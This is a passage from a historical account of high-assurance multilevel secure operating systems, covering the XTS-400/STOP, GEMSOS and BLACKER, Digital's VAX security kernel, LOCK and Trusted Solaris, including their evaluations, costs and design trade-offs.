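The XTS-200 added a Unix-like environment. Its developers probably chose B3, a lower class than A1, because it did not require a proof of the design, so they could change the system without repeating SCOMP's most specialized work. Their reasons are not recorded, however.

The XTS-300 did not need the Security Protection Module because Intel's processors had acquired similar functions. Landwehr and colleagues, in their study of the 80286 chip, describe privilege levels, a descriptor check on every memory reference, and an instruction for checking a caller's arguments at the caller's own privilege level. The chip also used descriptors to control which programs could access each device.

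The XTS-400 came after the Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme, had replaced the Orange Book. The scheme lists security features separately from assurance, which it grades from EAL1 to EAL7. An "augmented" rating means the product meets some requirements beyond its level. The XTS-400 met the Labeled Security Protection Profile, a standard list of features for systems with labels. OSNews reported that the XTS-400 was the first operating system to reach EAL5 or higher.

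The XTS-400 still had four rings. Ring 2, which once held SKIP, now provided a Linux-like interface. *Certification Report No. CRP242 XTS-400 STOP Version 6.4(UKE)* (2008), from CESG, the British government's computer security authority, describes this interface as hiding the multilevel environment from applications. Many Linux programs ran unchanged, according to *Validation Report BAE Systems Information Technology, Inc. XTS-400 Version 6.4.U4* (2008) from NIAP, the US certification body. But every window on the screen had to have the same label, and administrators had to leave the graphical display to run trusted commands. The evaluation also left out mail servers and other network services.

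The XTS-400 also enforced integrity labels, which Kenneth Biba of MITRE had proposed in the 1970s. These labels stopped less trustworthy programs from altering more trustworthy data, which the Bell-LaPadula rules did not prevent. The system also used them to separate the operator's powers from the administrator's.

The British evaluators repeated all of BAE's tests and tried 65 attacks of their own without finding an exploitable flaw. They saw apparent weaknesses in the source code and recommended fixing them, though they judged them impossible to exploit in the evaluated configuration. CESG also listed covert channels left over from earlier versions, including the one through exhausted resources. It advised setting a longer delay, the remedy Honeywell had used in 1981.

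The 2008 evaluations in Britain and the United States covered closely related versions of STOP, and both included work above EAL4. The countries in the scheme had agreed to accept one another's results only up to that level. The target for STOP 7.3.1 was EAL4, which BAE Systems (2012) advertised as the highest rating the international agreements recognized.

### Why the kernel ended up in guards

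A guard connects two networks of different classification and controls what passes between them. Logicon built one for the Navy, the ACCAT Guard, which handled mail and database queries. According to the Department of Defense proceedings, a security officer had to review and approve everything moving from the higher network to the lower one, then confirm the decision, before a trusted program lowered the label. Logicon also built a guard for the Army's Forces Command that could release some data automatically if the data had a recognizable format and the flow stayed below a set rate.

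Labels suit a guard well. The designer gives the software that talks to each network that network's label. The kernel stops the low-side software from reading high data and the high-side software from writing to the low side, even if either contains a Trojan horse. The release program is the only part of the application that needs permission to write down, so reviewers can concentrate on it. On an ordinary operating system, a flaw in any privileged program could open another route between the networks.

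A guard also avoids most of what made SCOMP hard to sell. It does one fixed job, so its developer must learn the unfamiliar interface only once. Users on the two networks do not log in to it or install software on it, which makes it easier to keep out programs that might exploit a covert channel. Slow kernel calls matter little when a person reads every message. Logicon had already demonstrated its guard software on ordinary UNIX and planned to move it to KSOS and then to SCOMP, so it wanted the kernel for protection rather than functionality. LOCK, another labeled system, similarly became the basis of the Standard Mail Guard.

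The kernel relies on a filter to determine whether a message is safe to release, but the XTS-400's certificates did not cover filters. BAE sold ready-made filters and a package called SAGE for writing new ones, but CESG listed both as outside its evaluation. If a filter wrongly approves a Secret document, the kernel lets it through, as designed. Buyers could get filters evaluated separately. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, which draws on certification records, shows that BAE obtained a US certificate for a set of military message filters in April 2006.

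### Ownership and certificates in 2026

BAE Systems still owns and sells STOP, which now stands for Secure Trusted Operating Program. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* lists it as part of two products, XTS Guard 7 and XTS Diode, and as a separate license for other developers. The company says that STOP's mandatory controls cannot be turned off or removed, and that STOP is less than a tenth the size of the Linux kernel.

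STOP 8.8.2 has a current Canadian certificate, which sec-certs' *BAE Systems STOP™ 8.8.2* lists as valid until September 15, 2028. It provides much less assurance than the earlier certificates did. BAE had this version evaluated against a protection profile for general-purpose operating systems, which assigns no EAL. Evaluators of STOP 7.3.1 had to examine source code and do their own vulnerability analysis, while the newer profile requires a basic description of the interfaces and a survey of publicly known weaknesses. The newer profile also assumes that the hardware is trustworthy, whereas the XTS-400's evaluators treated the hardware as part of the product.

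The certificate does not cover label enforcement either. The requirements that sec-certs extracted from BAE's security document cover encryption, audit, software updates and ordinary access control, but not the control of information flow between labels. The last certificates known to be based on tests of STOP's label enforcement against the Labeled Security Protection Profile date from 2008, though STOP may still enforce its labels as well as it did then.

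## GEMSOS and the BLACKER network encryption system

After SCOMP, Honeywell's group settled for lower ratings on more ordinary hardware. Gemini Computers, a small company in Carmel, California, tried to reach A1 on standard Intel processors. Roger Schell helped found the company and joined it full time in 1984, after retiring from the Air Force and from his post as deputy director of the NSA's computer security center. Gemini's main product was a security kernel called GEMSOS, the Gemini Multiprocessing Secure Operating System, which other companies could build into their own products.

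In *An Interview with Roger R. Schell* (Yost, 2012), Schell said that Gemini first aimed for B3 because it could not afford the formal proofs and saw no market for A1. It switched to A1 for its first large contract, because the NSA needed an A1 operating system for part of BLACKER, a system for encrypting traffic on military networks.

### Segments, rings and layers

GEMSOS labels processes, devices and segments. Segments are blocks of memory whose labels never change, and they are the only stored objects with labels. GEMSOS checks access to segments the same way Multics did, but Multics's trusted code also managed directories and mailboxes. The GEMSOS kernel has no files, directories or mailboxes, so software outside the kernel has to build them from segments.

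Each label has a secrecy part, with 16 levels and 64 categories, and an integrity part, with 16 levels and 32 categories. Kenneth Biba's integrity rules reverse the Bell-LaPadula rules. A process may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and may change only data that is no more trustworthy. According to Schell, Biba worked out the rules for a Strategic Air Command network that sent new targets to Minuteman missiles, where altered data was a greater danger than stolen data.

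GEMSOS provides eight rings of privilege on Intel's 80286 and 80386 processors, which have only four in hardware. William Shockley, Tien Tao and Michael Thompson of Gemini described the method in a paper for the National Computer Security Center's *11th National Computer Security Conference* (1988). Five rings belong to the trusted computing base. Ring 5 is for an operating system or database, ring 6 for applications that the site has approved, and ring 7 for anything else. A process can use only three of the eight at a time, usually one for trusted code and two for application code. Because the trusted code is in the process's own address space, most requests to it do not require a slow switch to another process.

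The kernel's structure came from a file storage system Schell had worked on at the Naval Postgraduate School. *The Naval Postgraduate School Secure Archival Storage System, Part II* (Cox, Schell and Perdue, 1981) described a kernel of four layers, each of which depended only on the layers below it. To demonstrate this, the team removed the upper layers one at a time and showed that the rest still ran. Schell compared the method to a mathematical proof, in which each layer is a lemma for the next. If two layers depended on each other, a reviewer could not show that either was correct without first assuming the other was. GEMSOS has 14 such layers, according to *GEMSOS Security Kernel RTOS*, a 2010 data sheet from Aesec, the company Schell ran after Gemini.

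The storage system also avoided the file-lock leak described earlier by using event counts, which are counters that only increase. The writer raises one counter before changing the data and a second one afterward. A reader checks the second counter, copies the data, then checks the first. If the two numbers match, the copy is good. Otherwise, the reader tries again. The reader never locks or changes anything, so the writer cannot detect it.

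### What the customer had to build

The GEMSOS kernel enforces only the label rules. Logins, audit and the permissions set by a file's owner belong to outer rings of the trusted computing base, where a customer can replace them without changing the kernel. Aesec's diagram of the product also shows file systems, databases, network software, command shells and program libraries outside the kernel.

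Cynthia Irvine's 1995 paper *A Multilevel File System for High Assurance* analyzed a file system that Gemini had designed to run on GEMSOS without any exemption from the label rules. The file system shows how much work such a design involves. Irvine had earlier written papers with Schell and was sympathetic to the approach.

The designers' first problem was that the level and category counts above allow about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> labels, too many to create directories for in advance. Instead, the first time a process ran at a new label, the trusted computing base gave it a single starting object, from which the file system built everything else. Only a process with an exemption could keep one list of file numbers for all labels, so each label had its own list, and a file's full identifier included its label.

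The designers rejected files with parts at different labels, partly because they could not decide where to store such a file's size and dates. They allowed upgraded directories, as Multics did, but only a trusted process could delete one. Users could mostly avoid these directories by using symbolic links, small files that point to another location. A Secret directory could contain a link to a Top Secret file, which made the file system look like a single tree.

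Irvine concluded that a general-purpose file system was possible on an A1 base. Customers would still need programs to run on it. In 1988 Gemini was working on a UNIX emulator, a way to run some MS-DOS programs, and a version of the Oracle database, all outside the trusted computing base. The MS-DOS work could not support programs that bypassed the PC's standard input and output routines, as many did for speed.

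### An A1 rating for one component

In 1988, Gemini planned to have the whole trusted computing base evaluated at A1, including logins, audit and owner-set permissions, and to finish in 1989. The A1 rating came in 1994 and was narrower, covering the Gemini Trusted Network Processor, which consisted of the kernel and its hardware, as an "M-component" (M for mandatory access control).

This type of rating came from the *Trusted Network Interpretation* of 1987, which adapted the Orange Book to networks. It let evaluators rate one part of a network on its own, assuming that other parts would handle owner-set permissions, identification and audit. Gemini had some influence on these rules, since the document thanks Gemini's Shockley and Steve Padilla for their "many inputs."

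An M-component could reach A1 with much less work than a complete system. Everything inside the boundary needed a formal specification, a comparison of that specification with the code, and a search for covert channels. The kernel was small and seldom changed, whereas login and audit software changes to suit each customer. Including that software inside the boundary would have meant revisiting the A1 evidence after every change.

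SCOMP's A1 rating was for an entire operating system, so the two ratings are not equivalent. A buyer of the Gemini processor got A1 assurance that data would not flow between labels against the rules, but had to supply the missing functions and have them evaluated to build a complete A1 system. In its data sheet, Aesec promises full multilevel security "out of the box," which is fair only for the separation of labels.

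### How BLACKER used the kernel

BLACKER encrypted traffic between computers on the Defense Data Network, the military's counterpart to the early internet. Each computer connected to the network through a BLACKER front-end device, so the network's own switches and lines carried classified data only in encrypted form. Computers at different classifications could then share one network. A connection worked as follows:

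1. A computer sends a message to its front-end device. If the device has no key for that destination, it asks an access control center for permission.
2. The center checks whether the labels and permissions of the two computers allow them to communicate.
3. If they do, a key distribution center supplies a key to the front-end devices at both ends.
4. The sender's device encrypts the message but leaves readable the addressing information that the network needs. The receiver's device decrypts it.

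The two centers controlled which computers could exchange data, so a back door in either could have connected a Top Secret machine to an unclassified one. Schell recalls that the NSA wanted the GEMSOS kernel for the access control center because Unisys, the contractor, had an operating system that could meet either the speed or the security requirement but not both. According to Aesec, the kernel managed and distributed keys from inside special NSA hardware. Two Unisys engineers described the kernel's role at public conferences. Clark Weissman said that Unisys had used it in BLACKER's design and implementation, and Jon Fellows said that the cryptographic and key distribution functions relied on it along with other trusted components. Shockley and colleagues' paper reports both statements, so this evidence also comes through Gemini.

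The need to prove BLACKER secure also changed its design. Weissman and Levin (2011), in *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway*, recall that the Defense Department wanted to be able to suspend the Bell-LaPadula rules in an emergency and restore them afterward. This seemingly harmless requirement made the security theorems impossible to prove and halted the project. The solution was to relax only the permissions for individuals in an emergency and to enforce the label rules at all times.

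The first BLACKER program began in the late 1970s, and MDWiki's *Blacker (security)* dates the first fielded devices to the late 1980s. How long they stayed in service is unclear. *Multilevel Security Within the Army Tactical Command and Control System* (Loper, June 1993) lists BLACKER and CANEWARE, another network encryption system, among its subjects, so the Army still had some interest in BLACKER then. Neither the NSA nor Unisys seems to have published an end date for BLACKER or named CANEWARE or any other system as its successor.

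### Other reported uses

Almost everything known about other uses of GEMSOS comes from the companies that sold it.

| Organization | Use of GEMSOS | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NATO's Atlantic command | Gemini computers and 50 labeled workstations | Gemini, 1988; an accepted design by the contractor Contel |
| NATO's Iberian Atlantic command | A similar system | Gemini, 1988; Contel's winning bid |
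| Martin Marietta | Trusted network access and file transfer | Gemini, 1988; demonstrations |
| Grumman | A front end to computers at different levels | Gemini, 1988; a demonstration |
| British Ministry of Defence | Guards for its CHOTS office network | Aesec, 2010 |
| The Pentagon | A front end to IBM mainframes at different levels | Aesec, 2010 |

The first four entries show that customers were interested, but not that anyone used the systems for daily work. Aesec describes the British and Pentagon systems as deployed but gives no dates or quantities. Weissman and Levin provide some outside support for the product's standing by naming GEMSOS as one of the few accredited, high-assurance platforms for multilevel work, though Weissman had been Gemini's customer on BLACKER.

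### Schell's argument about subversion

Schell wanted A1 to guard against subversion, his term for planting a back door in a system during its development, shipping or updating. The trap door that he and Paul Karger put into Multics had reached the Pentagon this way. Testing is unlikely to find a good back door, because its author can make it respond only to a secret input.

Schell told Yost that each division of the Orange Book was meant to counter a different attacker. Division C was for stopping amateurs, such as a bored college student. Division B was for systems whose applications might be hostile but whose operating system was sound. Only Division A, whose one class was A1, covered an enemy who had tampered with the operating system. Schell's superior at the NSA had asked for a way to trust a commercial product with the agency's most sensitive data even if the KGB might have built it,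 and Schell thought nothing below A1 could provide that.

The A1 requirements address subversion in two main ways. Developers must match the code to a formal specification, a process Weissman and Levin describe as a line-by-line comparison. Code with no counterpart in the specification could be a Trojan horse or a trap door. The vendor must also protect the product during delivery to the customer. GEMSOS does this with a "crypto seal," a cryptographic code that ties each piece of software to the label of its source. The receiving machine rejects software whose seal is missing or wrong.

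The distinction between B3 and A1 is less sharp than Schell suggests. B3 also required developers to match the code to a written specification, though not a formal one. A1 added a requirement for secure distribution.

A more serious objection is that A1 leaves out other places where an attacker could plant a back door. The proofs cover the design, and people check by hand that the code matches it. A1 did not require anyone to verify the compiler, the processor or its firmware. Schell knew of the problem, since he and Karger had described a trap door hidden in a compiler in their 1974 report. Weissman and Levin met a milder form of it when they built a later encryption system. Most of the few errors they found late in testing came from their compilation tools, and they rewrote parts of a standard code library in case someone had planted malicious code in it.

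The objection about applications added later is weaker, because the kernel stops an ordinary application, even one written by a hostile intelligence service, from moving data between labels. But the application can still damage or misuse data at its own label, and some products need new trusted code. For example, Aesec's *GemSeal Guard*, a proposed device for carrying low-level traffic across a classified network, needs two new trusted functions, one to seal packets and one to release them, and both would need accreditation.

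Aesec's *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017) also cites field experience as evidence, quoting Schell's statement that at least six systems based on security kernels ran for years against hostile governments "without a single reported security patch." This is weak evidence, because few people outside government could examine these systems, and their owners had good reason not to report flaws. A1 makes subversion harder, because an attacker has less code to hide in and more reviewers to get past, but it does not rule subversion out.

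The other difficulty was finding buyers. Schell estimated that a high-assurance kernel takes 10 to 15 years and tens of millions of dollars to build and evaluate, but that a developer could then use it in a new product within a couple of years. Building such a kernel makes economic sense only if many products share it, and few customers wanted those products. Weissman and Levin's encryption system had taken seven years and was close to certification when their management cut its funding, saying there was no market.

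### Is GEMSOS still for sale?

In 2017, Aesec described GEMSOS as commercially available. The company's website was still online in April 2026 and listed product concepts and an address for inquiries, but its newest dated item was a talk from December 2023. This is not enough to establish that a customer could buy a working product in 2026.

A buyer would probably have to pay for some development. Under Aesec's proposal for the GemSeal guard, the customer would sponsor moving the kernel to the chosen hardware and then getting it accredited. The 1994 rating applies to an old version on 80286, 80386 and 80486 processors. Gemini had an approved plan for extending the rating to new versions, but the NSA program behind it ended along with the Orange Book evaluations.

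## Labor and speed costs of two A1 projects, the VAX security kernel and LOCK

Gemini left most of the operating system for its customers to build, but two larger projects of the 1980s aimed for A1 on machines that would also run existing software. Digital Equipment Corporation worked on a security kernel for its VAX computers from 1981 to 1990. Honeywell, and later a company split off from it, built LOCK (Logical Coprocessing Kernel) for the government between 1987 and 1992. Neither project completed an A1 evaluation, but both left measurements of how high assurance affects a project, mostly the loss of speed in Digital's case and the labor required in LOCK's.

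### Why Digital ran VMS in virtual machines

Digital first considered the design that had failed on the PDP-11, a small kernel with an emulator on top. The emulator would have imitated VMS, the main VAX operating system. Paul Karger, who had attacked Multics with Schell, now worked for Digital, and his paper with Zurko and colleagues, *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, explains why Digital rejected the design. Writing the emulator would have cost about as much as writing VMS itself, and Digital would have had to update it every time VMS changed. Customers who wanted UNIX would have needed a second emulator.

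Digital chose instead a virtual machine monitor, a program that gives each user or group of users what looks like a whole computer, on which they run an ordinary operating system. The monitor has to imitate only the processor's instruction set, which is simpler than an operating system and seldom changes. VMS and ULTRIX, Digital's version of UNIX, could run on it with few modifications.

The monitor labeled virtual machines and virtual disks rather than processes and files. It separated classifications by machine, as later virtual machine products would. To change levels, a user returned to a trusted program in the kernel and requested a connection to a different virtual machine. A hostile user who took complete control of the copy of VMS in one virtual machine could affect only the other virtual machines that shared its disks.

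The VAX was not designed to support a virtual machine monitor. It had four rings of privilege, and VMS used all of them, but the monitor needed the most privileged ring. Digital therefore fitted four virtual rings into the remaining three by running the two innermost rings of VMS in the same real ring. This removed the hardware barrier between those two rings, but it did little harm because VMS already let any program in the second ring move to the first at any time, so the barrier guarded only against bugs.

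Some instructions would have let VMS detect that it was not running in its usual ring. One of them, MOVPSL, lets any program read the processor's status, including the current ring. Hall and Robinson's *Virtualizing the VAX Architecture* describes how Digital changed the microcode, the built-in program that carries out a processor's instructions, so that MOVPSL returned the virtual ring in a virtual machine. The instructions for moving to a more privileged ring were too complicated to handle this way, so the microcode passed control to the monitor, which imitated their effect.

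VAX software operates disks and other devices by reading and writing a series of control registers, and imitating each of those steps would have been slow. Digital instead had the virtual machine store its whole request in memory and then make a single call to the kernel. This required new device drivers for VMS and ULTRIX, which took a few engineer-years, about the same effort Digital usually put into supporting a new VAX model.

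### Speed and fuzzy time

Digital wanted software in a virtual machine to run at least half as fast as on the bare hardware. The finished kernel ran at 30 to 90 percent of the speed of native VMS, depending on the workload, so some programs missed the goal.

This was still a large improvement on KVM/370, the secure version of IBM's VM/370 that System Development Corporation built between 1976 and 1982. KVM/370 ran at 10 to 50 percent of the speed of VM/370. The gap between the two projects is wider than these figures show. VM/370 was itself a virtual machine monitor, so KVM/370's percentages exclude the ordinary overhead of running virtual machines, which Digital's include.

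Digital's developers also used the kernel for their own work. Karger and colleagues reported that on a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers edited text, compiled programs and formatted documents on one VAX 8800 running the kernel. They thought it was the first security kernel to support its own development team.

Some of the slowdown came from defending against covert channels. The worst timing channel came from the hardware. When two processors share a path to memory, heavy use by one slows the other. A Trojan horse at Top Secret could send a 1 by using memory heavily and a 0 by staying idle, and a program at a lower level could read the bits by timing its own memory accesses. The kernel could not stop the processors from sharing the path.

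Digital responded with "fuzzy time." A receiver needs a clock accurate enough to tell a slow access from a fast one, so the kernel made every clock in a virtual machine inaccurate. It delivered timer signals at slightly random moments, and did the same with notices that a disk transfer had finished, because a program could also use those as a clock. This cut the channel to a small fraction of its earlier rate but used 5 to 6 percent of processor time. The overhead affected every program, whether or not anyone was trying to leak data.

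### Why Digital cancelled the kernel

Work on a prototype began in 1981, and a 1982 study found the project feasible. The prototype was running by 1984, but full testing at customers' sites did not start until late 1989. Digital cancelled the project on March 1, 1990. By then the kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, but the formal specification that A1 required was unfinished. The National Computer Security Center was still analyzing the design.

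People who worked on the project have given several reasons for the cancellation.

- **No Ethernet.** Digital had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, to save development time. Potential users complained about this.
- **Aging hardware.** The kernel needed the microcode changes, and Digital's later processors did not include them. It ran on the VAX 8800 and four related models, which by 1990 were slow and expensive compared with newer ones.
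- **Export controls.** The State Department restricted exports of operating systems in classes B3 and A1. The government did not want foreign experts to study these systems, or foreign targets of US intelligence to protect themselves with them. Karger's team expected the controls to interfere with many sales, even to close NATO allies.
- **Too few buyers.** Steven Lipner, the manager who made the decision, thought that the product would lose money.

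Digital had plans to fix the VAX security kernel's technical problems, but Lipner argued that the market would never repay the cost because the kernel was a time-sharing system and most customers had moved to workstations. In his history of the Orange Book, he gives an insufficient market as the only reason for the cancellation and calls the kernel's evaluation the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor.

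Some of the engineers disagreed and reported strong demand. Digital did not publish a sales forecast, so outsiders can't check either view, but Lipner's seems more likely to be right. Potential users who complained about missing Ethernet were interested in a secure VAX, but not necessarily in the one Digital had built. Karger and colleagues had rejected the emulator partly because it would cost too much to maintain for the "limited market" for A1 systems. They had also expected export controls on a secure system from the beginning. The delay made both problems worse, because time-sharing was going out of use when Digital finished the kernel.

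Hall and Robinson, who were at Digital, state that the company did not sell the kernel and that no VAX on the market supported virtual machines. Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, writes that the kernel went into the VAX 8800, citing a personal communication from someone at Compaq, which had bought Digital. Hall and Robinson's account is more reliable. The confusion may have come from the microcode changes, which Digital did implement on the 8800.

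### LOCK's separate decision processor

The National Computer Security Center started LOCK to find out how far secure design could go, and wanted a system that met or exceeded A1. Honeywell won the contract in 1987. When it left the computer business in 1989, the LOCK team became an independent company, Secure Computing Corporation. Richard Smith, who worked there, compiled the project's cost records.

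LOCK made its security decisions on a second computer called SIDEARM, connected to the main one by fast shared memory. When a program tried to open a file, the main computer sent the request to SIDEARM for a decision. SIDEARM held the master copies of all labels and permissions and usually wrote the audit record. A hostile user on the main computer had little chance of reaching the code and tables used to make these decisions. Other programs could keep running while one waited for a decision.

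LOCK's main computer was a Motorola 68020 machine from a small UNIX vendor. Fewer than 1,000 lines of LOCK's code ran in the processor's privileged mode, although the entire trusted computing base had 115,887 lines. Users worked in LOCK/ix, a version of UNIX that ran as an ordinary program, and each user had a separate copy for each security level. LOCK's rules still applied to the UNIX superuser, who can normally override every permission.

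The government wanted LOCK to reach at least 80 percent of the speed of a comparable UNIX system. After several rounds of improvements, LOCK scored about 97 percent as high as the vendor's own UNIX on a commercial benchmark for multiuser systems. LOCK had an advantage in this comparison because it used SIDEARM's processor as well as the main one, while the vendor's machine had only one. A buyer willing to pay for a second processor could therefore avoid most of the loss of speed, at least on that benchmark, though LOCK's checks may still have taken substantial processing time.

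### Type enforcement

Besides labels, LOCK had a second set of mandatory rules, called type enforcement. LOCK put each running program in a domain and gave each piece of data a type. A fixed table listed what each domain could do to each type, and neither users nor privileged programs could bypass it.

Suppose a system has to pass mail from a Secret network to an unclassified one, but only after a review program has checked it. A simplified table might look like this:

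| Domain | Unreviewed mail | Reviewed mail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret-side mail program | Read and write | No access |
| Review program | Read | Write |
| Unclassified-side mail program | No access | Read |

Mail can reach the unclassified side only by going through the review program, because no other program can create reviewed mail. A Trojan horse in the Secret-side program cannot skip the review. LOCK's designers called such a chain of programs an assured pipeline.

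Labels alone cannot express this rule. If the Bell-LaPadula rules let data flow from A to B and from B to C, they also let it flow directly from A to C, so they cannot force it to pass through B. Type enforcement also handled trusted processes better, because a program that needed an exemption from the label rules could have access to the few types it worked on and nothing else. SELinux, a security system for Linux, later used type enforcement too.

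### What the assurance work cost

Government contracts required detailed time records, so Smith could sort LOCK's hours by task.

| Activity | Labor hours |
| --- | --- |
| System engineering | 28,848 |
| Trusted computing base software | 64,448 |
| Formal assurance of that software | 37,581 |
| LOCK/ix | 18,250 |
| Disk encryption software | 19,490 |
| Assurance for the encryption | 6,582 |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 |
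| Total | 211,391 |

Honeywell and Secure Computing spent 64,448 hours writing LOCK's trusted software. Formal assurance added 37,581 hours, or 58 percent, which is almost 19 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. Across the whole program, both kinds of assurance together added 44,163 hours to 167,228, or 26 percent. These hours exclude hardware and program management. LOCK cost about $23 million in all.

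Smith warns that 58 percent may be too high, because the total it is based on omits the trusted software's share of system engineering and testing. But the figure also understates the work needed for A1, because the formal assurance work was incomplete. The formal assurance hours include 9,217 for matching the specification to the code, but these covered only planning the method and applying it to LOCK's data structures and two of the services in the trusted computing base. Matching the rest would have taken many more hours.

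Programmers also wrote the trusted code slowly, producing 1.8 lines an hour for the trusted computing base, compared with about four for the LOCK/ix kernel, which needed less assurance. LOCK/ix was faster to write partly because it started from an existing UNIX kernel. The rest of the difference is probably due to extra work for high assurance that the 58 percent figure leaves out.

The proofs depended on Gypsy, a specification language with an automatic theorem prover. The mathematicians wrote 33,895 lines of Gypsy, and 61 percent of them were lemmas, intermediate results that the prover needed. The proofs took so long to run that one mathematician kept three computers busy running three proofs at once. Some staff also doubted that the prover was sound, but the proofs were too long to check by hand. The team had more success with shorter proofs written for other mathematicians to read, although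 a human reader might miss an error that the software would catch.

Secure Computing decided against an A1 evaluation. It was a new company short of money, and evaluators could have demanded expensive changes to documents that government reviewers had already seen, or objected to the design itself. It gave the assurance documents directly to customers, who used them when deciding whether to approve the system for classified work.

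### The Standard Mail Guard and Sidewinder

By the early 1990s, military offices were buying ordinary PCs and building a separate network for each classification. They carried data between networks on disks and tapes. LOCK, which Smith calls "a solution looking for a problem," had been designed for users at text terminals.

Secure Computing had paid for network software with its own money, and in 1992 LOCK could take an email message from a network at one security level and deliver it at another. The company spent about two years and $9 million more turning this into the Standard Mail Guard, which mainly connected Secret networks with sensitive but unclassified ones. A user on the Secret side had to read each outgoing message and confirm that it was unclassified. The first installation began operating in 1994, and military and government sites around the world later used the guard.

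About half of the development work on the guard went into making LOCK faster and more reliable, even though LOCK had already exceeded its speed target. The acceptance test had 89 parts and took more than 500 hours to run.

LOCK's proofs were of little use for the first guard. They showed that the system enforced the label rules except where privileged software bypassed them, and the guard's mail software had to bypass them to work. In later releases, Secure Computing extended the formal policy to specify how the guard should behave, which made the proofs relevant again.

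In late 1994, Secure Computing announced Sidewinder, a commercial internet firewall. It had essentially the same structure as the guard, using type enforcement to force traffic through a chain of checking programs. LOCK never became a general-purpose product, but its type enforcement reached commercial customers through Sidewinder.

### Which flaws the formal work found

Smith also recorded how the LOCK team discovered flaws in the mechanisms that enforced labels.

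| Method | Share of label flaws found | Share of assurance hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Formal design specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 11% | 34% |

The three formal methods found 68 percent of these flaws in 47 percent of the hours. The proofs required formal specifications to be written first, so they look more efficient than they were if only their own hours are counted.

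The figures are biased against testing because LOCK began as research, and its managers put formal work ahead of testing when money was short. The team never systematically tested every kind of access between a set of levels. When the guard's developers ran such a test, they found numerous flaws in the label mechanisms. More testing on LOCK would probably have lowered the formal methods' share.

Over 90 days, developers, testers and the assurance team found about 205 flaws of every kind in the guard. The assurance team found 39, or 19 percent, with a third to a half as much effort as the testers. Only 24 flaws, or 12 percent (Smith's abstract gives 14 percent), involved multilevel security, the kind that the formal methods could detect.

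Specifications and proofs together still found about half of the guard's label flaws. But the formal model described only who could read and write what, so a proof could not show that the system would crash under load. Smith judged that LOCK, despite its formal assurance, was too unreliable for serious use. The guard inherited about 300 known flaws from LOCK, none of which involved multilevel security.

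## Compartmented mode workstations and Trusted Solaris

LOCK's designers had planned for users at text terminals, but in the 1980s many offices were moving to workstations, UNIX computers that showed several programs in separate windows. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US military, wanted them too. *Compartmented Model Workstation* (Cummings, Fullan and colleagues, 1987) explained that DIA thought commercial workstations could greatly improve its intelligence data systems if it could connect them securely. DIA had MITRE work out what such a workstation would need.

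### Why analysts wanted several classifications on one screen

An intelligence analyst might write a Secret report for a field command from Top Secret sources while checking place names in an unclassified database. Some of the sources would belong to compartments, the intelligence agencies' word for categories, and few analysts had access to every compartment. The analyst could use a system-high workstation, which would mark even the Secret report Top Secret, or a separate terminal for each classification.

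Under DIA's rules, a computer ran in "compartmented mode" if all its users held a clearance for the highest level on the machine but did not all have access to every compartment. DIA therefore called its new product a compartmented mode workstation, or CMW.

DIA started from the Orange Book's class B1 and added features, some from higher classes. Nextgov's *Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications* (1996) lists labels on individual windows, labeled networking, a trusted path and finely divided privileges. George Liddle of Hewlett-Packard told Nextgov that an ordinary B1 system had to run all its windows at one level, a limit the XTS-400 still had in 2008.

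These additions were mostly features, and assurance stayed near B1. The Defense Department's 1985 guidance had called for B2 on a machine that held more than two kinds of compartmented information. Digital's workstation supported up to 2,000 compartments, so a site that used even a few would have had less assurance than the guidance recommended.

MITRE built a prototype to show that the requirements were practical. *Compartmented mode workstation* (Berger, Picciotto and colleagues, 1990) reports that the prototype could run off-the-shelf programs without changes. DIA accepted much weaker assurance than SCOMP had offered in order to get a wider range of software, since hardly any ran on SCOMP.

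### The labeled screen and the trusted path

The workstation maker Sun Microsystems sold Trusted Solaris, the best documented of these systems. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and still publishes its manuals. The Trusted Solaris 8 edition of the *Trusted Solaris User's Guide* describes a session step by step for new users.

At login, the user chose whether to work at one label or several and set the highest label allowed in the session. The desktop had several workspaces, each a full screen of windows, and the user could give each workspace its own label. A text editor started in a Secret workspace ran at Secret, and every file it created was labeled Secret. A colored strip on each window showed its label. If the user moved a Secret window into a Confidential workspace, the window remained Secret, so windows with different labels could appear side by side.

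The user's home directory looked like one directory but was a set of hidden directories, one for each label. From a Secret workspace, the file manager showed only the Secret files. The Bell-LaPadula rules would have let the user read Confidential files too, but this arrangement kept Secret and Confidential files from getting mixed up.

A band called the trusted stripe ran along the bottom of the screen, and ordinary programs could not draw on it. The stripe showed the label of the active window, and it displayed a special symbol whenever the user was interacting with the trusted computing base, for example to change a password or a workspace's label. This direct connection between the user and the trusted software is called the trusted path.

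The stripe guarded against the fake session prompts that the designers of the Pentagon's Multics had decided to tolerate. On Trusted Solaris, a program could draw a perfect copy of the password box, but the symbol in the stripe would not appear. The protection worked only if users looked for the symbol. Under the manual's instructions, users were to call an administrator at once if the stripe itself was missing.

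Sun also had to change the X Window System, the standard software for drawing windows on UNIX machines. An ordinary X server, the program that controls the screen and keyboard, lets any program read text that another program has offered for copying. According to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide*, Sun's version kept separate copies of such shared objects for each label. Menus and pop-up boxes could not take keyboard input away from another program, a restriction Oracle describes as a way to keep typed text out of files at the wrong label.

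### Pasting from a Secret window into an Unclassified one

Copying and pasting is the most natural way for a user to break the no-write-down rule, as when an analyst copies a sentence from a Secret window and pastes it into an Unclassified one. The most detailed account of how a CMW handled this is an IBM patent filed in 1994, *Integrity mechanism for data transfer in a windowing system*, by Carson, Ranganathan and colleagues. In this design, a trusted program called the Selection Manager stands between the two windows.

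1. The Unclassified program asks the X server for the highlighted text. An ordinary server would pass the request straight to the Secret program.
2. The modified server sends the request to the Selection Manager instead, along with the labels of both sides.
3. The Selection Manager compares the labels. This paste would lower the label of the data, so it checks whether the analyst has permission to downgrade. If not, it displays a refusal, reports a failure to the Unclassified program and writes an audit record.
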